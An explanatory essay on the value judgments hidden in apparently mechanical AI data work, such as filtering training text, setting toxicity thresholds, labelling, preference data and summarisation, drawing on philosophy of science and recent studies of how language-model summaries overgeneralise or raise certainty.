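# Hidden value judgments in apparently mechanical AI subtasks

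## What are these subtasks, and what counts as a value judgment inside one?

Companies and laboratories build AI systems such as chatbots through many data-processing steps. They gather text, delete the parts they do not want, label examples, ask people which of two answers is better and turn those opinions into a training signal. Much of this work looks clerical because it follows a written procedure or its output seems easy to check. But some of it involves value judgments, which are choices that depend on what someone thinks is good, important or fair, and that the facts alone do not settle.

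Suppose a team has to remove the low-quality comments from a forum archive before training a language model on the rest. Removing spam is uncontroversial, but other comments are harder to judge. One correctly explains how to bleed a radiator but swears in every sentence. Another is in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, which a checker for standard English would score as full of errors. A third is a tenant's furious post about an eviction. The instruction doesn't say whether swearing, dialect or anger counts as low quality, so whoever writes the filter decides, and the only record of that decision will probably be a line of code.

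*Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of training text that draws partly on 378 million Reddit posts. The team dropped every comment shorter than 500 characters and every comment with fewer than three votes (upvotes minus downvotes). One reason for the vote rule was that low scores are more common on content likely to lead to "emotionally-charged discourse". Somebody who wanted a model to understand how people talk in a quarrel would have kept more of that content. The team concedes in a footnote that "quality filter" is a poor name, since such filters select text by criteria that are "inherently ideological". Caveats like this are rarely passed on with the data. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers tend to treat an established dataset as neutral and lose sight of the subjective decisions that went into it.

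Filtering for anger directly, with emotion-detection software, would create another problem. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance et al., 2025) tested such software on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. One popular model, SpanEmo, wrongly detected anger in 25% of non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in African American English, so an anger filter that relied on it would also filter by dialect. For the tweets heavy in dialect, the researchers let only three African American annotators who speak it decide what was angry. That was itself a choice about whose view counts, and with so few annotators, the exact percentages deserve some caution.

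### From web page to trained model

The comment filter is an early step in a longer process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document one such process in full, for a family of language models. They began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They then used rules to delete spam, adult sites, very short and very long documents, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored every document for quality, and the scores later helped determine what stayed in the training set.

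A classifier of this kind learns from examples of good text that somebody has to pick. Ettinger and colleagues picked chatbot conversations and answers to questions. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) reconstructs the older filter for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. That filter's examples were books, Wikipedia and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Both are called quality filters, but they measure different things. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) observes that quality filtering carries an implied judgment about which values to prefer, although people often take it to be fairly neutral.

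Labelling happens at several points. An annotator, who may be a person or an AI model, reads an item and assigns it a label under a labelling scheme, which is the set of categories, definitions and instructions that determine which labels are possible. Engineers often call the results "ground truth". *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021) prefers "target labels", because a model is trained to reproduce them whether or not they match reality. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the values of whoever commissions the labels reach the annotators through the task instructions. Labels are also used in cleaning. For example, the *Dolma* team trained its toxicity filter on a public set of comments already labelled for toxicity.

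After a model has learned from the cleaned text and then from example answers, it produces two responses to the same prompt, and a person or another AI model picks the better one. The developers store the result as a preference pair, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They use many such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any response a numerical score, and then adjust the original model so that its responses score well. Lambert (2025) describes this sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and notes that it is now only one part of the training that follows the first stage. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly, as Ettinger and colleagues did. With either method, the model can learn only the preferences recorded in the pairs.

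Summarising is part of this process both as a product and as a step in research and oversight. Users ask chatbots for summaries, and summaries were among the first outputs on which researchers tried the preference method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that human raters judged the summaries better as a result. A researcher may read condensed versions of two hundred interviews. A person who supervises an AI agent may read a one-page digest of a log thousands of lines long, and will probably never look for anything the digest omits.

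### A working test

The definition of a value judgment suggests testing each step by asking whether two people who agree on every relevant fact but care about different things would do it differently. If they would, the step requires a value judgment, even if nobody notices making it.

Repairing a broken character encoding is a mechanical task. When software misreads a file and prints "cafÃ©" where the writer typed "café", there is one right correction, and people would make it whatever their politics. AI researchers call such tasks "crisp", and use "fuzzy" for tasks where competent checkers can disagree about the answer.

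Deleting "toxic" pages, by contrast, does involve a value judgment. Toxicity has no single definition, as the *Dolma* team acknowledges. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes an experiment by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), who ran a widely used toxicity scorer on the tweets of prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of these accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Two people could agree on what such an account says, who wrote it and how its readers took it, and still disagree about deleting it if one cared most about sparing newcomers from insults and the other about letting a community speak in its own way.

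Removing exact duplicates can involve a value judgment, though it looks as safe as the encoding repair. A computer can establish that two documents are identical, but not that the second copy is worthless. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of their documents at this stage were exact duplicates. They deleted them, while noting earlier evidence that documents with many copies tend to be of somewhat higher quality, and later repeated some documents according to their own quality score. A text's weight in the data therefore depended on how closely it resembled the chosen examples instead of how often it appeared on the web. Hardly anyone would object to deleting many of the copies, since the crawler had visited the same page twice. On Reddit, however, the *Dolma* team removed duplicates partly to thin out "copypasta", blocks of text that users paste repeatedly as a joke. An engineer who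 wants efficient training and a linguist who wants the model to reflect which jokes everyone on the site knew could agree on which texts are identical, but the engineer would delete the copies and the linguist would keep them.

### Four ways in

Choosing categories involves value judgments. Dorn and colleagues grouped more than forty emotions into seven categories, with annoyance, envy and rage all labeled as anger. Someone using those labels cannot build a filter that catches rage but not annoyance.

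Value judgments enter through the choice of what to include. *Abstracted Away* (2026) is partly a first-hand account of a class assignment in which students cleaned medical records to model insurance risk, and learned to accept the removal of people like themselves as a reasonable sacrifice. *Abstracted Away* argues that such cleaning is most likely to remove the groups that a wrong prediction would hurt most.

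Value judgments enter when someone weighs two kinds of error, a choice philosophers discuss under the name "inductive risk." A stricter toxicity filter removes more abuse but also more harmless text. The *Dolma* team tried a lenient setting, which removed 5.5–7.3% of the content, and a strict one, which removed 29.1–34.9%. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on the team's tests, but the team chose the lenient setting because it needed the volume. It described the trade-off as one between test performance and quantity of text, but the choice also determined how much abuse to tolerate and how much harmless speech to lose.

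Value judgments also enter when someone combines several people's answers. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compares two ways to merge five ratings of the same comment. If four raters find a comment not at all toxic and the fifth finds it extremely toxic, the median is "not at all toxic" and the maximum is "extremely toxic". Only 1% of the comments in the dataset were extremely toxic by the median, while the maximum scores were spread fairly evenly across the scale. A moderator who thinks the lone objector may be the person under attack has a reason to prefer the maximum.

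### Values, biases, noise and mistakes

Many bad labels don't involve a value judgment. Suppose four annotators mark the same comment, friendly but full of swearing, as abusive. Their labels are identical in the database, but their reasons differ. One misread the instructions, which is a mistake. One was tired and would have chosen differently an hour later, which is random noise and tends to average out over many labels. One saw that an AI tool had already suggested "abusive" and was swayed by it, which is a cognitive bias, a systematic influence on judgment that people usually fail to notice. Only the last made a value judgment. That annotator understood the task, would give the same answer tomorrow, and thinks swearing has no place on a forum that children read.

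Unlike the others, the last annotator would not change the label after hearing an explanation of how it came about. In *Values in Science*, Elliott and Korf describe beliefs about what is desirable as relatively stable commitments that people would endorse on reflection. They note that calling biases and mental shortcuts "values" can seem a stretch, but they don't rule it out, because some philosophers use the word for anything besides evidence that sways a decision.

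In a reply titled *Addressing the reproducibility crisis*, Douglas and Elliott (2022) object that the philosopher Robert Hudson conflates value-ladenness with bias. The two sides largely agree that bias is a systematic deviation from the truth. But Hudson calls any factor that makes a conclusion less likely to be true "non-epistemic", a word philosophers also apply to moral and political values, which makes the two easy to confuse. For data work, it seems better to keep them separate. A classifier can be biased about whether the writer of a tweet was angry, because that question has a true answer to deviate from. How much anger a training set ought to contain has no such answer, so a choice about it cannot be biased in this sense, however objectionable it may be.

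Real labels seldom come with an explanation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. The rest can't all be attributed to values, since two raters may read an ambiguous request differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a diagnostic for whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared answer or several valid ones. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses annotators' backgrounds to discard erratic labels while keeping systematic disagreement, and on synthetic data it recovered the correct labels better than conventional methods did. But even a stable disagreement between groups may come from knowledge, as when the annotators who speak a dialect know what its phrases mean and the others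 don't.

For the same reason, a measured distortion does not by itself show that a value judgment caused it. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) reports that people who clean data shift their corrections towards an expert's cue and flag valid entries as errors, whatever their role or seniority. These habits can badly distort a dataset even if nobody wanted that result.

The evidence on dialect is more mixed. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect became significantly less likely to call it offensive. They seem to have been missing a fact, although the notice may also have reminded them to be fair. The same review describes 2022 research in which annotators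 who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, so attitudes seem to be involved too. We can't tell from the 2019 figure how much of the gap comes from missing information and how much from attitudes.

In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward separates four claims that are easy to confuse. Values may justify a choice, they may motivate the person who makes it, someone's values may influence it indirectly, or the choice may affect things that people value. A measured distortion can be good evidence that a choice affected something people value. Claims about motive or justification need other evidence, such as the instructions, the reasons people gave at the time, or an experiment that holds the facts fixed and changes the goal.

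The absence of a motive is weak evidence that a choice involves no value judgment. Ward considers the reply that a scientist can always avoid value judgments by flipping a coin between options that the evidence leaves open. An engineer could set a toxicity threshold that way, or leave it at the software's default, without being motivated by any view about speech or abuse. The filter would still delete some people's comments and keep others. On Ward's account, choosing at random also means giving up on justifying the choice.

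## Could a technician leave the values to someone else?

An engineer who runs a toxicity filter might say that the company chooses the values and the engineer only applies the procedure. Scientists have often described their work this way, and philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether they are right.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, set out the best-known argument that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. He wanted to find a value judgment inside the scientific method itself because he thought the usual arguments were too weak. One is that scientists choose which problems to study, but a critic can reply that this choice comes before the science begins. Another is that scientists have feelings like anyone else, but good scientists try to keep them out of the results.

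Rudner started from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis completely certain, so whoever accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, in the ordinary ethical sense of "bad". So scientists make value judgments as part of their job. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We would want much more evidence before passing the drug.

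Rudner argued that accepting a hypothesis involves a value judgment, and he left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out whether scientists notice themselves making one. He pointed out that statisticians mostly used three customary significance levels, which set how often they risk a false alarm, and he quoted a textbook's remark that there was "nothing sacred" about them. A scientist who follows the custom doesn't have to deliberate, but still accepts a particular rate of error.

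### From costs to a threshold

The argument becomes exact when we apply it to a rule for deleting web pages. Suppose a classifier estimates p, the probability that a page is harmful, and that its estimates are reliable, so that 40% of the pages it scores at 0.4 really are harmful. Let C_delete-good be the cost of deleting a harmless page and C_keep-bad the cost of keeping a harmful one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Deleting a page is a mistake only if the page is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_delete-good. Keeping the page has an expected cost of p × C_keep-bad. Deleting is therefore better when

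p × C_keep-bad > (1 − p) × C_delete-good,

which rearranges to

p > C_delete-good / (C_delete-good + C_keep-bad).

If we give deleting a harmless page a weight of 1 and keeping a harmful one a weight of 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 0.1. If we reverse the weights, it is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so weights of 100 and 900 would also give 0.1. Setting the threshold at 0.5 treats the two errors as equally bad.

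Imagine 1,000 pages, of which the classifier scores 600 at 0.05, 300 at 0.4 and 100 at 0.95. Two teams use the same scores but different thresholds:

| Threshold | Pages kept | Harmful pages kept | Harmless pages deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 30 | 185 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 150 | 5 |

The teams agree about the probability for every page but end up with different datasets. Under the first team's penalties, its own rule loses 455 points and the second team's rule would lose 1,355. Under the second team's penalties, its own rule loses 195 points and the first team's rule would lose 1,695. No further fact about the pages would show that one team had chosen wrongly.

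### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgment, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. A doctor inoculating a child needs to be surer of this than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe for both uses, the verdict may be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard would not help, because the vet would then reject vaccine that was good enough for the monkey. Jeffrey thought the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet decide.

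Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.97 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the strongest objections to his view and conceded that such difficulties "may be fatal" to it. He also admitted that physics textbooks list laws without attaching probabilities to them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, arguing in part that they must communicate their results in a particular form.

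The philosopher Isaac Levi gave Rudner a different reply in 1960. He separated accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it, as Franco (2024) explains in *A Historical Perspective on Value Judgments, Value-Neutrality, and Values in Science*. On his view, a person can believe something without any practical aim, and the rules of inference determine how much evidence belief requires. James Leach objected in 1968 that he could not imagine an account of belief that had no connection with action.

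Levi's distinction might cover an engineer's belief that a page is abusive, but it does not cover deleting the page, an action that affects whoever wrote it and whoever later uses the model.

Jeffrey's advice fits data work better, but it is hard to follow. An engineer who took it would keep every page, attach its score and let each user of the data choose a threshold. That would be an improvement where it is affordable, since a researcher who studies hate speech and a company that builds a tutor for children need different pages. An ordinary filter deletes pages and leaves no probability to report, so people who receive the dataset can't tell whether a missing page scored 0.11 or 0.99, and usually don't know that it existed.

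Even if the scores are kept, somebody has to train a model. Jeffrey contrasted betting with skating on a frozen lake. A bettor can adjust the stake to suit his confidence, but a skater can't scale the risk in this way because the ice either holds or breaks. Training is somewhere in between, because developers can show a model the doubtful pages less often instead of dropping them. To decide how much less often, they have to weigh the same two errors. The finished model then goes to many kinds of user, so the developers have made one decision for both the doctor and the vet. In this setting, Jeffrey's argument gives weak support to the claim that an engineer can leave the values to others, but it is a good argument against using one filter for every purpose.

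### Decisions inside the evidence

Jeffrey's division of labour also assumes that scientists can gather the evidence without weighing errors. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that they often can't. One of her cases is a study of the pollutant dioxin that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. An expert read the slides again in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a team of seven pathologists did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. Douglas reports tumours in 20 of the 50 female rats on the middle dose in the first reading, 27 in the second and 9 in the third.

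The 1990 team used newer categories that were supposed to make the task clearer. Its seven members still disagreed, so they voted, and they called a result a consensus when four of them agreed. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that reading.

Pathologists risk needless regulation if they call every borderline growth cancerous, and harm to the public if they call none of them cancerous. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would remove the problem only if borderline growths were equally common in every group. In this study they were concentrated at the higher doses, where other liver damage revealed the dose groups. A statistician who followed Jeffrey and reported only a probability would have calculated it from counts that already depended on the pathologists' decisions.

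The categories had changed, and experts can honestly see different things in a slide, so the three counts do not show that anyone's concern for industry or public health changed a reading. In all three readings, rats given the middle dose had significantly more tumours than undosed rats. The readings differed on how dangerous dioxin looked, which regulators needed to know to set a limit.

The labels behind a toxicity classifier come about in a similar way. An annotator hesitates over a comment before ticking "toxic", but the database records only the tick. When the classifier later scores a page at 0.4, that score depends on thousands of such ticks.

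### When nobody knows the probability

A single number such as 0.4 may also be more exact than the evidence allows. The economist Charles Manski recommends using a range instead. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), he describes partial identification, a method that combines the data with only the assumptions researchers can defend and finds every answer compatible with both.

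Missing data are a simple example. Suppose reviewers check 100 pages with the same score. They can judge 60 of them, of which 12 are harmful, but they don't understand the slang in the other 40. The share of harmful pages could be anywhere from 12%, if none of those 40 is harmful, to 52%, if all of them are. Checking more pages would not narrow this range much if the reviewers kept finding slang they didn't understand.

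A team with a threshold of 0.1 should delete these pages whatever the true share is, and a team with a threshold of 0.9 should keep them. A third team might count deleting a harmless page as a loss of 3 and keeping a harmful one as a loss of 7, which gives a threshold of 0.3. Its loss per page would then be between 1.44 and 2.64 if it deletes them, and between 0.84 and 3.64 if it keeps them. The team should delete them if it wants to limit the worst outcome, and keep them if it is willing to hope for the best one. Jeffrey thought both attitudes were poor rules for decisions in general, although he allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise. So a team can act without pretending to know the true share, as Manski recommends, but it has to choose how cautious to be as well as how much weight to give each kind of error.

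In welfare economics, Manski's field, the official view is that society sets the goals and the economist works out which policy serves them best. But Manski observes that in realistic studies economists commonly choose the goals themselves, drawing on guesses about what society values, studies of people's preferences and a wish to keep the mathematics manageable. An engineer who waits for the company to say how bad each of two kinds of error is may well end up making that judgment too.

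### Words that describe and judge

Suppose the classifier were always right about which pages are harmful. Deleting the pages it flagged would then carry no risk of error, so Rudner's argument would no longer apply, but someone would still have had to decide what "harmful" means.

Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) gives the example of "open-minded", which describes how a person tends to respond to new evidence and also praises them for it. "Toxic", "high-quality" and "helpful" are thick in the same way. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls empirical claims "mixed claims" if they contain a term whose definition depends on a value judgment. "This filter improves the quality of the data" is a mixed claim, and an experiment can test it only after somebody has decided what good data are.

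Franco takes an example from the philosopher Kristen Intemann. Psychiatrists distinguish depression from ordinary sadness partly because depression impairs the functions most essential to well-being, such as sleeping, eating and relationships. The distinction therefore relies on a view about what a good human life includes. A doctor can still be right or wrong about whether a particular patient is depressed.

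Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that replacing the thick word "intelligence" with a technical definition, as some researchers have tried to do with Spearman's g, does not get rid of the values. Spearman's g is a statistical factor that captures what people's scores on many mental tasks have in common. At best, it covers only the most general kind of ability that interests researchers, and there have long been worries that it varies with the tasks in the test. Institutions have also used intelligence tests to sort children into different kinds of schooling, and such uses influence which abilities researchers decide to measure.

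The same applies to defining toxicity as whatever a certain classifier scores above 0.8. The definition is precise, but somebody chose the classifier's training examples, and people delete the high-scoring pages because they think toxic pages are bad.

A technical definition can relieve a technician of part of the decision. If a client wants to delete every page that contains a word from a fixed list of swear words, the technician can do it without having a view on swearing, because the client has made the value judgment. This division of labour is fair if the client knows roughly what the list will remove, but often only the technician can find that out.

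### How far this reaches into machine learning

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li focus mainly on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. A benchmark combines a dataset with a way of scoring performance, and its designers must decide which tasks matter enough to include. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) describe how test conditions can also favour one kind of model. One model may do better with little data and another with plenty, so their ranking depends on how much data the testers supply. Dotan and Milli argue that after a neural network's success in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, researchers increasingly compared models in settings with abundant data and computing power. In their view, this favoured the centralisation of power and did some harm to privacy and the environment.

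Biddle (2020) argues in *On Predicting Recidivism* that people who design software to predict whether a defendant will reoffend must make trade-offs that reflect values. Such software seems to put Jeffrey's proposal into practice, since the program supplies a score and the judge makes the decision, but on Biddle's argument the score already depends on those trade-offs. Gabbrielle Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies the argument from inductive risk to the same kind of software and treats disputes about its fairness as partly disputes over how to weigh errors.

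In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) raise the possibility that a score could wrong someone even without a decision. They discuss COMPAS, a program that gave a risk score of 8 to a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours and a 3 to a white man whose record included two armed robberies. One author thinks the score itself wronged the woman. The other doesn't find this intuitive if nobody acted on the score or learned of it. If the first is right, reporting a score can wrong someone even when the decision is left to others.

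Anyone who takes over responsibility for a filter must also be able to check it. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, proposes two conditions for scientists to control a tool. Its behaviour must respond to the standards that their field accepts, and at least one of them must be able to explain, by those standards, how it reached its result. Both conditions are matters of degree. A network that detects cancer from an irrelevant mark on the image fails the first, however accurate it looks. Ratti rejects the view that machine learning takes control away from scientists altogether, but argues that using it can commit them to subtle choices of method that affect the aims of their science. His standards concern knowledge, so his argument does not by itself show that moral values are involved, but it does suggest that a manager who can't find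 out why a filter deletes what it does has only nominally taken over the decision.

### Which values are legitimate?

Showing that a choice depends on values does not show that any particular values are acceptable. Manski quotes a 2022 article by Holman and Wilholt, who wrote that philosophers of science increasingly accept that values are an inherent part of scientific inquiry. But Elliott points out in *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* that there are several versions of the idea that science should be free of values, and a person can reject one and keep another.

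Douglas suggests that values can legitimately help decide how much evidence is enough, but cannot take the place of evidence. On this view, an engineer may lower the threshold for deleting a page because abuse hurts people, but may not raise the page's estimated probability of being abusive because of its politics. The rule is more useful for thresholds than for definitions, because the people who decide what "toxic" means are using their values directly, and it is hard to see how they could avoid it.

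Philosophers also disagree about whether evidence can correct values. Franco describes Elizabeth Anderson's view that people should revise their value judgments in light of experience, especially emotional experience. Franco also describes Audrey Yap's objection that this might let people call a prejudice objectively true if they could make an empirical case for it.

The threshold formula does not help with any of this, because it works with whatever costs someone enters. One company may set the cost of keeping a harmful page at 9 out of concern for the people abused on it. Another may choose the same number because the page could embarrass the company. Both will use a threshold of 0.1 and delete the same pages.

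## What does a summary decide when it shortens a text?

A summariser chooses which facts to keep, though the task can look even more clerical than filtering because it is only supposed to make a text shorter. Suppose a housing association replaces the heating in a block of 50 flats and writes a twelve-page report on the first winter. The winter was mild, and bills fell in 38 of the flats. Top-floor tenants, two of whom have asthma, complained that their bedrooms were colder than before. The finance officer tells the board that bills fell in most flats, while the tenants' representative tells it about the top-floor complaints and the asthma. Both statements are true, but a board member who heard only one would get the wrong idea of the report.

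Anyone who shortens this report has to decide which claims to keep, how strongly to state them and whose views to include. "The new system cuts bills" is a much stronger claim than "bills fell in one mild winter". An instruction to be accurate rules out invented flats and wrong totals, but it doesn't determine which true sentences belong in a fifty-word summary, and it only partly determines how to word them.

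The usual automatic measures of accuracy don't reliably show whether a summary represents each speaker fairly. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, show this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls the idea a waste of money and Ringo would prefer pastries. They scored several summaries with BERTScore, a standard measure of how closely two texts match in meaning. A fair paraphrase scored 0.62, a summary that left Ringo out scored 0.71, and one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72.

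### How strongly to state a claim

Scientists often word their conclusions carefully, so their papers are a good place to see how summarizing changes the strength of a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Most were of abstracts, drawn from a set of 200 from leading science and medical journals, and 600 were of full medical articles.

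Two coders marked a conclusion as broad if it generalised in at least one of three ways. A "generic" describes a whole category without a number or qualifier, as in "parental warmth is protective". A present-tense claim presents what happened to a study's participants as something that happens to people now. An action-guiding claim recommends something, where the original may only have described a result. One original conclusion was that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. In the summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, the drug became "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients.

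Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for a summary, ChatGPT-4o produced 65 broad conclusions, LLaMA 3.3 produced 89, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 31. The difference from the originals was not significant for any Claude model.

For the 100 full articles, the researchers also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, this ratio would imply about 55% for the models, not the 97% you would get by multiplying 20% by 4.85. The comparison covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, so the other seven models might have done better or worse.

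Asking for accuracy often backfired. When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a plain request. DeepSeek's broad conclusions on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. The instruction also didn't mention scope, which may matter because a broad claim like "This drug is effective" doesn't look inaccurate to someone checking for false statements.

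The coding was strict enough that changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" made a conclusion count as broad, though many readers would not object to that change. Peters and Chin-Yee also judged each summary against the scope of the original, without checking whether the evidence would have supported a broader claim. That standard seems right when someone asks only for a summary, but less clearly so when a patient asks what a study means for her.

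A summary can also keep the scope of a claim and change how confident it sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this certainty distortion. If c(x) stands for how certain a text x sounds, on a scale from 0 to 1, then rewriting an original text changes its certainty by

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than its source.

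Nobody can measure c directly from a text, so Belem and colleagues estimated δ by comparison. They showed GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, both texts without revealing which was the original, and asked which one stated the main finding with more certainty. They then asked again with the order reversed, and counted the pair as a tie if the model picked a different text each time. The model's answers matched the consensus of 129 people better than the average person's did, though the people agreed only weakly with each other.

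The team tested five models on single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Distortion ranged from 12.5%, when GPT-5.4 nano simplified radiology findings for patients, to 75.3%, when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrote scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. Plain paraphrasing of the scientific sentences changed their certainty in 37.5–64% of cases. These rates include even slight differences, and certainty is hard to judge, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

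The direction of the changes is more telling, since the judging model wasn't told which text was the original. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. One radiology report gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as a possible explanation for what the scan showed, and Alibaba's Qwen3 stated it as the cause. But Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it in the radiology sentences, and GPT-5.4, the full-sized model, raised certainty in 15.1% of its news rewrites and lowered it in 31%.

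Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In the scientific text, most of the change came with the first paraphrase. The radiology sentences started with about three times as many hedging words, which left more for later paraphrases to remove, but Belem and colleagues don't claim that this explains the difference.

They also tested whole abstracts, in a task meant to imitate a literature review. The models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims, raising it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. This task is closer to how people use summaries, but the researchers have tested their measure less thoroughly on whole documents.

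The two studies reached conflicting results on a possible remedy, which is to lower the model's temperature. This setting controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the lower setting. Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased certainty distortion by 9–20%, mostly by making claims sound more confident.

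Both results could be correct. The studies used different models and measured different things, and a summary can keep the past tense and the sample size while losing a "may". Peters and Chin-Yee summarised whole abstracts, and only 400 of their 4,300 abstract summaries were generated at temperature 0. Belem and colleagues rewrote single sentences and compared temperature 0 with temperature 1. Removing randomness probably makes a model produce its most likely wording more consistently. That would help if this wording stays close to the source, but hurt if it is a confident phrase from a news story. Neither study tested this explanation, so for now it would be unwise to rely on temperature as a safeguard.

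More specific instructions helped somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and leave the certainty of the text unchanged. The share of claims whose certainty changed in the news rewrites fell from 64.3% to 41.9%, and increases in certainty became about as common as decreases.

Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses applies when a summariser deletes the word "possibly" from a diagnosis. A radiologist who writes "possibly" leaves the treating doctor to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. A summariser who deletes it in effect accepts the diagnosis on the doctor's behalf, usually without knowing what treatment would follow or how harmful a mistake would be.

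### Whose views get space

Suppose 100 residents comment on a plan to close a shopping street to cars. Ninety are in favour and ten are against, and the council wants a 200-word summary. The summary could give each side space in proportion to its numbers, or it could include every view, however few people hold it.

| Rule | Words for the 90 | Words for the 10 | Words per supporter | Words per opponent |
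|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space in proportion to numbers | 180 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| At least 50 words for each view | 150 | 50 | 1.7 | 5 |
| Equal space for each view | 100 | 100 | 1.1 | 10 |

Twenty words are enough to report that ten people objected because disabled drivers would lose their parking, but not to explain where those drivers park now or what would solve the problem. If the council wants only 20 words in total, the opponents' proportional share is two words, so in practice the summary leaves them out.

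Proportional space makes sense if a council wants to predict a referendum. If it wants to know whom the plan would hurt, it has good reason to guarantee each view a place, since losing a parking space is just as hard for a disabled driver when ninety other people like the plan. Giving the views equal space can make the street look evenly divided, although including the numbers corrects most of that. Deciding what counts as one view is harder. If the ten opponents have five different reasons, they could claim one place or five, and a group that knew the rule could split its objection into several to get more places.

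A system can make this choice before it writes the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) do this with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. They turn each review into a list of opinions, such as a good plot or poor pacing, and use a formula to find the overall verdict with the smallest combined distance from all the reviews. A language model then puts that verdict into words. They report that this gave more consistent results across models than having each model weigh the reviews as it wrote.

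The result still depends on how someone combines the distances. In the street example, the verdict "for" is at distance 1 from each of the ten opponents and 0 from everyone else, while "against" is at distance 1 from each of the ninety supporters. If we add up the distances, "for" wins with a total of 10 against 90, and the verdict doesn't reflect the opponents at all. If we count only the largest distance from any one person, both verdicts score 1. Aghaebe and colleagues average verdicts that tie, so the result would be mixed. Choosing between these formulas is still a value judgment, but writing the formula down lets other people find that judgment and object to it.

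Without an explicit rule, models tend to represent unusual opinions less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) describes a test of 18 models on 3,000 opinions that people in the United States wrote about ten public questions. General-purpose models agreed only weakly with people's ratings of summaries, so the researchers trained a small scoring model on 4,500 human judgments.

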